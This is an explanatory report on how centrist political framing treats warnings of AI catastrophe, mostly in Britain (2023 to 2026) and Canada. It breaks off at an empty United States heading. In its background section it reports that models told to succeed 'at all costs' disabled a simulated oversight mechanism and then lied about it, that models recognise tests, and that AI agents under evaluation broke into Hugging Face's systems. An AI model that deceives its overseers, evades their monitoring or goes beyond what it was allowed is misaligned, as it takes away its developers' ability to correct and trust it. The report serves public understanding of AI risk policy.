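# How centrist framings position catastrophic AI risk concerns in democratic politics

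## What centrist framing is and what warnings of AI catastrophe say

Centrist framing means presenting a position as reasonable because it lies between two others that the speaker describes as extreme. Politicians do this on taxes, immigration and most other subjects. In arguments over artificial intelligence (AI), the outer positions, or poles, usually belong to people who expect the technology to end in catastrophe and people who want it built as fast as possible. Opponents call these groups "doomers" and "accelerationists" more often than the groups use those names themselves. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister asked for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

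The people at the first pole warn that advanced AI could escape human control or kill very large numbers of people. Whether they are right doesn't depend on how a minister describes their claim. Likewise, whether a middle policy is wise doesn't depend on whether calling it "middle" persuades anyone, so the policy's merit and the label's persuasiveness need separate evidence.

### Two kinds of framing

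In the study of political communication, framing is the choice of how to present an issue. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, distinguishes equivalence framing, which describes the same facts in different but logically equivalent words, from emphasis framing, which stresses some considerations over others.

The classic demonstration of equivalence framing is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). University students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read the options in terms of lives saved. Program A would save 200 people for certain, while Program B gave a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A and 28 per cent chose B. A second group of 155 read the same options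 in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D gave a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22 per cent chose C and 78 per cent chose D.

A and C are the same programme, because saving 200 people out of 600 means losing 400. B and D are the same gamble, and the expected number of survivors is 200 in every case. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost matters a little less to them than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore seems more than a third as good as saving 600, so saving 200 for certain looks better than a one-third chance of saving everyone. Losing 400 seems more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so people prefer the gamble when the same options are described as losses.

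Brugman illustrates emphasis framing with the example of homelessness. One politician says that children are losing their right to a safe home, and another says that emergency shelters are expensive. Both may be right, but the statements give different information, so a listener's grounds for a decision depend on which one they hear. In a review that Brugman cites, about nine in ten of the frames tested in experiments were emphasis frames.

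Centrist framing is a form of emphasis framing. A minister who calls a bill the sensible middle adds a description of other people's positions and invites listeners to judge the bill by comparison with them. The fifty-point swing in the disease problem therefore doesn't show how strongly centrist framing affects listeners.

### The three steps

This invented example contains all the parts of centrist framing: "Some people want to shut AI down. Others want no rules at all. This government will do neither, and so we will ask developers to report serious accidents." The speaker describes two opposing positions, takes a position between them, and presents a policy as following from it.

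Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. Hardly anyone may hold one of the poles as described, or the speaker may stand much closer to one pole than to the other. And the policy seldom follows from the speaker's position between the poles, since dozens of measures lie between a ban and no rules, and the framing gives no reason to prefer, for example, accident reports to compulsory testing.

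The poles may not lie on the same scale, because "AI could kill everyone" is a prediction and "build it without limits" is a policy preference. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent is a moderate about the prediction but may still want a strict treaty, much as most people would want a reactor closed if it had a 5 per cent chance of exploding. Someone else may think catastrophe likely and oppose the treaty as unenforceable. Before he became Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan said that people should discuss catastrophic and nearer risks in a "yes, and" way instead of as alternatives. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, a friendly profile that reports the remark, still treats "doomer" as an accusation and defends him against it, saying he is "certainly not a 'doomer'".

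### Four labels for what happens to the warning

A speaker who claims to hold the middle position has to decide how to treat warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. The labels below are this report's own reading aid, not terms from the research literature, and the example sentences are invented.

| Label | What the speaker does with the claim | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Dismisses it as extreme | "Killer machines belong in the cinema, and they will not shape our policy." |
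| Deferred | Acknowledges it but postpones action | "We take these long-term dangers seriously and will return to them when the science is settled." |
| Narrowed | Converts it into a smaller risk | "By serious AI risk we mean criminals breaking into hospital computers." |
| Adopted | Accepts it as a premise of policy | "Because developers could lose control of future systems, they will need a licence to build them." |

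The labels describe passages rather than people, so one speech can have more than one label. They do not rate how good a response is. Rejection is the right response to a false claim, and a government that narrows the risk to cybercrime may still do useful work on cybercrime.

Narrowing may also have a psychological advantage. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20 to 10 per cent. People liked the vaccine less when it was described as working in half of cases than when it was described as working fully against one of two equally common strains. If the same preference holds in politics, people could prefer a promise to deal completely with a small, named AI risk to a promise to reduce a large, vague one. Applying the vaccine finding to government policy is a guess, though, and the two descriptions of the vaccine were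 of the same protection, while the two AI policies would offer different protection.

### What the warnings say

Warnings of AI catastrophe come in two main forms. One is about misuse, in which a person or a state deliberately uses AI to do enormous harm, for instance with a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the governments' 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025. The companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Misuse requires only a capable AI tool and someone with bad intentions, so this warning doesn't depend on a theory of how machines go wrong.

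The other form is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and note that some experts consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible. The most severe versions usually involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Someone could in principle order a system to escape control, but the more common worry is misalignment. A misaligned system pursues something its developers and users did not intend, and the problem of preventing this is called alignment.

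A company could build a system that pursues the wrong thing mostly because engineers train a modern AI system's behaviour rather than writing it out line by line. They score its outputs and adjust it, over a vast number of trials, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score is a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing the evaluators that it was correct without making it more accurate.

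Training can also fail when the score rewards the right thing. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the agent went past the coin to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same score in training, so the scores did not distinguish between the two goals.

An agent that ends up in the wrong corner of a video game harms nobody, so the argument needs further steps to reach catastrophe. A system with an unintended goal is often more likely to achieve it if people do not notice the goal or cannot switch the system off. A much more capable system might therefore produce false reports, hide its actions or resist shutdown, even without malice or consciousness. In laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" showed crude versions of this behaviour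 by disabling a simulated oversight mechanism and then making false statements about what they had done. Models also now regularly recognise test prompts as tests, so good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

In February 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged, in an assessment he chaired, that AI systems did not yet have the abilities that loss of control would require. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at the developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presents the break-in as the first time three conditions occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel, 40 experts appointed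 by the UN General Assembly, did not predict severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, went further two days later. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and "offer no convincing technical solutions". Bengio had a leading role in all three sources, so they are not independent of one another, although many other experts worked on the assessment and the panel's report.

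### Grounds for doubt

Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The first claim looks weaker since the summer of 2026. The second is harder to judge, because people did stop the Hugging Face intrusion, but only after it had begun. The laboratory evidence is also open to fair criticism. Telling a model to succeed "at all costs" comes close to inviting bad behaviour, and the models in such tests typically failed in basic ways or were easy to detect.

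Other critics question how the events are described. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined ordinary legal liability. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it misleadingly compares AI agents to human beings.

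The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because an agent can break into a computer both because its training went wrong and because a company failed to secure the computer. The panel's own immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The choice of which cause to emphasize matters because the security failure points towards liability law and the training failure towards research on training. Neither objection gives a reason to expect that people could control a much more capable system, though the break-in does not establish that they couldn't.

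### The 2023 statement and the Overton window

The best-known short version of the warning is a one-sentence statement from 30 May 2023. Its signatories wanted governments and the public worldwide to give reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" the kind of priority they give to preventing nuclear war and pandemics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The statement proposes no policy, so politicians with quite different plans could quote it.

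According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was kept short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The public list of names was meant to show them how many others shared that concern.

Political writers often describe such limits with the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without a backlash from voters. Joseph Overton came up with the idea in the mid-1990s while working at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. He wanted to explain to possible donors how an organisation that neither votes nor campaigns can still influence policy. The Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025) gives an example of a shift in the window. American society was lenient about drunk driving when Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980. After decades of advocacy,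 all 50 states have tough penalties, and a politician who proposed to weaken them would be very unpopular.

The Overton window is a metaphor, and nobody has a way to measure it. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* quotes a definition in which the window's edges depend on what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election". Those beliefs can be mistaken, so a position may seem unsayable in a parliament when many voters already hold it.

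The middle is even easier to move, because it depends on where the speaker puts the ends. Suppose 0 stands for no rules on AI and 10 for a worldwide ban on the most advanced systems. The midpoint is 5, which might be compulsory licensing. If a minister leaves out the ban and describes licensing as the extreme, the midpoint drops to 2.5, perhaps a voluntary code. Supporters of licensing now look extreme rather than moderate, although no new evidence has come in. Campaigners can try to shift the middle the other way by demanding a ban so that licensing looks mild. Experiments on the compromise effect, the tendency of an option to gain support when a more extreme one appears beside it, suggest how that might work.

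Speakers can also change their positions. *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction from the technology* (Lynch, 2026) reported on 2 December that Narayan had suggested he was worried about extinction, two months after the complaint about doomerism.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Government speeches show which poles a speaker described and whether the speaker rejected, deferred, narrowed or adopted the warning, but not whether listeners believed any of it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, can help assess whether a half-measure is a sensible hedge when experts disagree about a disaster, or whether it costs money and prevents almost nothing.

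The cleanest evidence on persuasion comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to different messages and compare their answers. Most of these experiments measure opinions within minutes, often without presenting counterarguments. The nuclear debate of the 1980s and the climate debate since 1988 included years of counterarguments, but each happened only once, so researchers can't test how different speeches would have changed them.

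Opinion surveys can measure how many people agree that AI is dangerous. They need a separate question to measure salience, meaning how much the issue affects people's votes, and the two answers can differ widely. Laws and election results are poor evidence that a centrist framing caused them, because a government may choose a policy for other reasons and call it centrist afterwards.

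## How British governments have described the middle, 2023 to 2026

British prime ministers and ministers spoke about AI often enough between 2023 and 2026 to show how their idea of a moderate position changed. Rishi Sunak and Andy Burnham both said they did not want to alarm anyone. In October 2023 Sunak quoted the warning about extinction and told people not to lose sleep over it. In November 2026 Burnham told MPs that AI might soon improve itself in ways nobody could be sure of controlling.

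The government removes party-political passages from the ministers' speeches it publishes on its website, and those are the passages in which a minister is most likely to describe opponents. In one speech from June 2026, the cut comes just before the sentence "This government takes a different approach", so readers can't tell what the approach differs from.

### Sunak before the Bletchley summit

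Sunak, a Conservative, spoke at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a few days before he hosted the Bletchley Park summit. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and said that the easy speech would have been about opportunities. A transcript, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, shows that he also listed dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud, and humanity losing control of a superintelligence, which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He read out the 2023 statement on extinction, then said that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk "right now" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

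Of the four labels, "deferred" fits best. Sunak gave the claim more credibility than a politician who wanted to bury it would have, but he did not ask for a law in response. GB News' *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'* quotes him as saying that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", which he called a point of principle. He also said that governments should not leave companies "marking their own homework". His middle option, between hasty legislation and self-policing by industry, was the AI Safety Institute, a public body that would test AI models.

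Rishi Sunak called this approach "proportionate". In City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, he describes it as protecting what needs protection while allowing "the maximum amount of innovation". That description favours innovation, although the word "proportionate" suggests an even balance.

Sunak argued against legislating mainly by asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something that people did not yet fully understand. That is a fair question about the details of a statute, but as a reason to wait, it assumes that people will understand AI before it becomes dangerous. Three years later, the directors of the institute he had founded told Burnham that the danger might come first.

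### From safety to security

Keir Starmer's Labour government put growth first. In January 2025 it published its reply to a plan it had commissioned from its adviser Matt Clifford. In the foreword to the science and technology department's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (DSIT, 2025), Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and promised to make Britain an "AI superpower". He contrasted countries that make AI breakthroughs with countries that have to buy them, a scale on which nobody wants to be in the middle. He mentioned safety once, as a national strength, and did not mention catastrophe.

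In its replies to the plan's recommendations, the government promised to consult on a law to protect people from "the critical risks" of the most powerful new models, and said it intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. This promise mattered more for catastrophic risk than anything in the foreword. The government did not specify in this reply which risks were critical, and it said the law was also meant to provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth". The target date was spring 2025. In autumn 2026 campaigners were still asking for a law on the most advanced AI, and the minister was still declining to introduce one.

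Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a select committee chair in a letter that the new name better reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

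The renaming seems to have narrowed the institute's focus less than those examples suggest. They all involve people using AI to do harm, but at the end of the letter Kyle cited the international report led by Yoshua Bengio and wrote that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the country could not afford to ignore them. He excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work but kept loss of control, although he did not mention it when explaining the new name. The whole letter makes clear that the government had not dropped the subject, but someone who read only the announcement could easily have concluded that it had.

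### The pragmatic approach and the call for a moratorium

By January 2026, the warning had respectable supporters in Parliament. In a debate for which the House of Lords Library prepared a briefing, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, who is hard to place at a political extreme. The MI5 chief had spoken of future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

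Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, told a business audience on 28 January that Britain had "a pragmatic approach on regulation", which she explained meant not holding companies back with unnecessary red tape (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*). She used the phrase "Goldilocks moment", borrowed from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to describe Britain's strengths and the money its start-ups had raised, although it sounds like a claim to the middle. Soon afterwards she promised to keep "our foot firmly on the accelerator".

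None of the four labels fits this speech, because Kendall did not mention the catastrophic claim. She focused on the harms of sexualised deepfakes and lost jobs, and praised the AI Security Institute as an advantage in setting standards. The word "pragmatic" usually implies that somebody else is dogmatic, but the only dogmatists she identified were people on "both the Right and Left" who say that Britain is broken, so her two-sided contrast was about national decline.

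The next day the House of Lords debated superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer with support from the campaign group ControlAI, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). According to the Church Times, the minister who answered, Baroness Lloyd, agreed that AI must remain "secure and controllable". She proposed to achieve this by making Britain a global leader in developing and deploying AI, which she said would "keep us safest of all". *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports that the government dismissed the call in this way.

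Lloyd accepted the aim of the moratorium's supporters but rejected their method. Whether her alternative works depends on which danger she had in mind. A country that leads in AI can better defend itself against criminals or hostile states that use it, and has more say when others write the rules. If the danger is a system that nobody can control, leading may only mean reaching it sooner. The argument that countries would cheat on a moratorium would have been a stronger reply, but it doesn't appear in her reported answer.

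Peers also argued about whether it was too early to act. At question time on 26 January, one speaker said that people still disagree about what superintelligence means and whether anyone can achieve it. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) attributes those words to Lord Hunt, but they read like a minister's answer. Baroness Harding argued against waiting, citing the Warnock committee, whose work on in vitro fertilisation she said had set standards long before the science made the practice possible. However, the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and the government appointed the committee in 1982, so the example better supports making rules quickly after a breakthrough than making them in advance.

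On 3 February a minister told the Lords that the government would "legislate where necessary", carefully and "without stifling innovation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government reused this formula in the autumn.

Hacking was the risk that ministers did treat as urgent that spring. In an April letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that new AI models could do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding security weaknesses. The letter dealt with the version of the danger that companies could act on by themselves, though writing to them about cybersecurity was not in itself evasive.

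Kendall first described one of the extremes on 8 June, when she said in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026) that some people found the challenge too daunting or thought "we should somehow try and 'pause AI'". She replied that a pause would leave the technology for others to exploit according to their own interests and values. Her reply doesn't address the prediction that an advanced system might escape everybody's control, and someone who wants a pause for that reason would not be reassured to hear that Britain should shape the technology before its rivals do. Her reply is also a weak answer to an international pause, which would bind the rivals too, though her objection would apply to a treaty that some of them ignored.

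### Narayan between "boomerism" and "doomerism"

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. After the Hugging Face break-in, a committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, in a letter published by UK Parliament. In September, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions, brought the argument about extinction to a mass audience. When another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, MPs questioned Burnham about AI's dangers. In his answer, reported in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, he acknowledged "risks to national security", a much narrower danger than extinction.

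In September 2026, Narayan left policy options open and was sceptical that AI posed an extinction risk. On 23 September he wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any (Narayan, 2026). He gave the fullest account of his own view five days later at the Labour Party conference, as reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026). Narayan said that when people in AI laboratories say they are very worried, "you have to take that seriously", and that testing models was "clearly insufficient". But he was much more focused on cybersecurity, and was also concerned about biological and chemical risks and about models that go beyond what people have asked them to do. He said that turning any of this into an existential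 question required jumping through "logical loops" that were "quite significant and severe".

That is mostly narrowing, with some rejection. It also includes an argument, which the earlier speeches did not. The loss-of-control story does require several steps, and each could fail, but he didn't say which he thought was weakest.

At the same conference, Narayan claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He gave two reasons, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*: Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a leading language model based on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

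John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that the minister was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on material it owns or has licensed. A developer that copies without permission risks a civil suit from the owners, but probably not a prosecution. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to the closest thing to a test case, the picture agency Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain.

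The lawyers' point is enough to refute the claim as a matter of law. The claim also has a political problem, because the government was trying to remove both obstacles Narayan relied on, high costs and copyright suits. In January 2025, as part of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, it had promised to expand public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030, speed up the building of data centres, and create a "competitive copyright regime" that supported both AI companies and the creative industries. A ban on training in Britain would also not apply to a system trained in California.

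Narayan called for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism" in the same week, on 1 October. In PoliticsHome's headline, the minister's complaint was that Westminster had too much "doomerism", so moving to his middle ground would have meant moving away from the warnings, even though the two words sound like equal and opposite errors. Some people did hold the doomer position. Lord Hunt had raised a moratorium, and the PoliticsHome opinion piece *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* had the same aim. Boomers are harder to find. The clearest British statement of their position in 2026 may be Kendall's promise about the accelerator, made on behalf of the government when Narayan was her junior colleague.

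Eleven days later, Narayan (2026) took a different tone in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, telling an audience at Imperial College London that people were crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and must build machines that leave human beings in charge. He mentioned the "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees and said the government took such warnings extremely seriously. He then said that responsibility began with protecting people from "new social harms", giving as examples a ban on AI-made intimate images and a social media ban for under-16s. Within a few sentences, he had moved from accepting the premise of superintelligence to citing measures that, whatever their merits, have no bearing on whether people can control it.

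Two details in this speech are hard to reconcile with what he had said at the conference. He told the Imperial audience that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island", which is the main objection to a ban that works through British copyright law. He also repeated the February promise almost word for word, saying that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", but left out the caveat about stifling innovation.

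His historical example involved stronger enforcement than his policy did. In 1833, he said, Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four people because earlier laws had achieved little without a body to enforce them. The obvious modern counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which has about a hundred technical experts, but the first factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills. In September, AJ Bell, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

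### The institute's letter and Burnham's "line in the sand"

On 29 November the institute's director and its research director sent the prime minister a four-page letter (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), which Self (2026) quotes at length in *Burnham*. They wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

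The directors also wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, or of recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human involvement), "may only become available once it is already under way". If that is right, a government that waits for proof will act too late, and Sunak's 2023 case for deferral fails. That doesn't make any particular law a good one, because a government can still legislate badly in a hurry. The directors were also open about how unsure they were.

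Burnham read from the letter the next day to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the exchange, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, in his newsletter, *The Radical Centre*. It separates the advisers' words from Burnham's. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes to the letter the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript those are Burnham's own words, and they go slightly further than his advisers, who called the question "highly uncertain" in the passage he had just read out.

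The government's own account, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), has him saying that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that nations must rally behind one principle: "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
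- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks. Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety based on these ideas. The AI Security Institute was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

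Here half of the catastrophic claim, loss of control, had become a premise. It was the reason for the compact, the committee and the speech, whereas Sunak had treated it as the least likely item on a list. The other half, mass death, was not mentioned. His office's release does not contain the word "extinction", and the directors described what might follow as "potentially significant consequences for harm".

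Burnham kept the reassurance, saying he was not speaking "to alarm anybody, or to create a sense that all is doom", and asking MPs to think of AI as a force for good. Whereas Sunak's disclaimer had led into a case for not regulating yet, Burnham's came in the middle of a request for urgent international agreement. It seems to protect that request from the charge of doomerism that his own minister had been making eight weeks before.

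Burnham also had less need to position himself between two camps. Hardly anyone openly opposes the principle that humans should stay in control, so he could present it as common ground. People disagree about what the principle requires. Taken literally, the first guardrail requires solving alignment, and the institute had just told him that nobody has reliable evidence that they can do that for much more capable systems. A strict reading would stop companies from building such systems until they could show control, which is close to what Lord Hunt had asked for in January. Under a loose reading, they could continue if they promised to try. Burnham did not say which reading he meant, and the compact's value depends largely on that.

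Nothing Burnham announced that day would compel an AI developer to do anything. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. The binding measures concerned cyberattacks. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, providers of essential services such as health and water would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours. Only the second guardrail would cover a developer that lost control of a model. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence and asked whether the companies would go along with the principles. Burnham said that he had been talking to them directly and that some of them thought intervention was needed.

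According to Lynch's Press Association story, the minister who had found the logical loops so severe suggested two days later that he was worried about extinction. *Ai Apocalypse* (Powell, 2026) quotes him as saying on Times Radio that he was "incredibly worried", but that article is a rewrite of a newspaper column, so the quotation is second-hand. In both accounts he went further than the prime minister, who had spoken only of loss of control.

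### Why the position changed

Burnham told MPs that the intervention had come from his conversations with AI companies, from the AI Security Institute and from talks with other leaders. His account is first-hand, so it has some value as evidence, but a prime minister would also prefer to credit experts and world leaders rather than a month of bad press coverage.

The institute's advice matches the new position most closely. Recursive self-improvement and the weakness of current safety techniques are both in the letter, and neither had figured in the earlier ministerial speeches. But the letter itself cannot have started the change. It is dated the day before a hearing, by which time Burnham had already taken "considerable advice" on what to say. It looks more like the formal record of advice he had been getting for some time. The institute sits inside a government department, and outsiders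 have not found it easy to hear from. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had been waiting since July for confirmation of a meeting. The prime minister himself decided to publish the letter, though none of this makes it insincere.

Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. "Even they are becoming worried," he told the committee. Yet both men had signed the extinction statement in 2023, the year Sunak quoted it and decided to wait. If they influenced Burnham, it was probably through what they told him about the pace of their own research, since their general worry was already known. Sam Altman of OpenAI was still on his list of people to call, so that conversation can't have influenced him.

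Cyberattacks explain the timing better than the substance. An attack in the last week of November had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though organisations that are newly anxious about AI may report more. Criminals using AI to attack a department is misuse, which by itself would justify the narrower policy that Narayan had defended in September. According to Breese, AI agents had also attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Those attacks bear more directly on loss of control, and reports of them were already public when he made his remarks about doomerism.

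Coxon's resignation came too early to be the trigger. Narayan was answering a question about it when he made the remark about logical loops, so he knew of the warning and was not persuaded. The resignation may have put the question in front of every minister for the rest of the autumn. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since July. He also needed a theme for the G20 presidency he was preparing.

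Most likely, the institute and the companies supplied the argument, the November attacks provided the occasion to make it, and the public row that began in September made it harder to stay silent. This is an inference from dates and similar wording, and cabinet papers or a candid memoir could overturn it.

The speeches provide even less evidence of their effect. A voter who heard Burnham say that he did not want to alarm anybody may have felt calmer, or wondered why he needed to say it. In nine weeks, Narayan moved from "logical loops" to worry about extinction. His words fit at least three ordinary explanations: he saw new evidence, he followed his prime minister, or an interviewer asked him a blunter question.

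## How Canada, the European Union, India and the United States have placed the warnings

British ministers' tone shifted between alarm and indifference over three years. Canada's first AI minister began by promising to give the warnings less weight. Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax, then fifteen days later met at the White House with some of the people who had issued them and signed an agreement on AI safety.

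### Canada

In his first speech as minister of artificial intelligence, in Ottawa in June 2025, Evan Solomon promised that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*. He was presenting his policy as a correction, implying that his predecessors had given both too much weight. Canadian law shows little sign of that emphasis. Justin Trudeau's government proposed rules for high-impact AI systems in Bill C-27, but the bill never became law. Trudeau's government had also been trying to balance regulation with economic benefit, according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*.

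Solomon called AI innovation a "bucking bronco" and said that regulating AI meant making sure "the horse doesn't kick people in the face", not finding a saddle for it. He had in mind harm to people's data and privacy, which makes this a case of narrowing. Neither outlet reports him mentioning loss of control.

He also argued that the United States and China had no desire to accept any constraint, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to go it alone. Canada is probably too small to restrain AI development by itself. That is a reason to seek an international agreement, but Solomon used it to justify starting with privacy. In Paris the same week he described two fears, that other states would "leapfrog ahead of us" and that there would be "unconstrained development without any ethics and values". The range of views between those two fears left out people who expect a catastrophe.

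The government published its national AI strategy a year later, in June 2026. Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, lists targets of up to 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption by 2031 and a rise in business use from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. "Protecting Canadians" was part of the title of one of the strategy's six pillars, but Ha reports that the plan lacked details on how the government would do this. Some of the imbalance arises because officials can't count disasters that didn't happen the way they can count jobs. They could still have set a target for how many models to test each year, or a date for a bill.

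Solomon had to respond to the warning itself on 9 September, the day after the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026) reports that Solomon called such warnings nothing new and said both regulatory and technical solutions existed. As a regulatory example, he gave privacy legislation with a new regulator to enforce it. A privacy regulator can fine a company for mishandling personal data but has no obvious way to stop an AI system pursuing the wrong goal.

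A week later, at a conference in Montreal, someone asked him whether he believed AI posed an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he replied, according to The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026). Saying "all" let him avoid answering yes, which would have led people to ask why his strategy included so little about existential risk, or no, which would have contradicted Yoshua Bengio, whose work he was there to fund.

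That day Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in Bengio and his non-profit, LawZero, to develop safe AI. The national strategy had given Canada's AI Safety Institute $50 million. LawZero wants to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, so the money directly funds work on the alignment problem. Solomon would not affirm the danger, but he was funding research that makes most sense if the danger is real. The investment also made sense as industrial policy, because he had promised the year before to "champion our champions" and Bengio is Canada's most famous AI scientist. Even if Scientist AI works, it won't stop companies from building other kinds of AI.

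### The United States in September 2026

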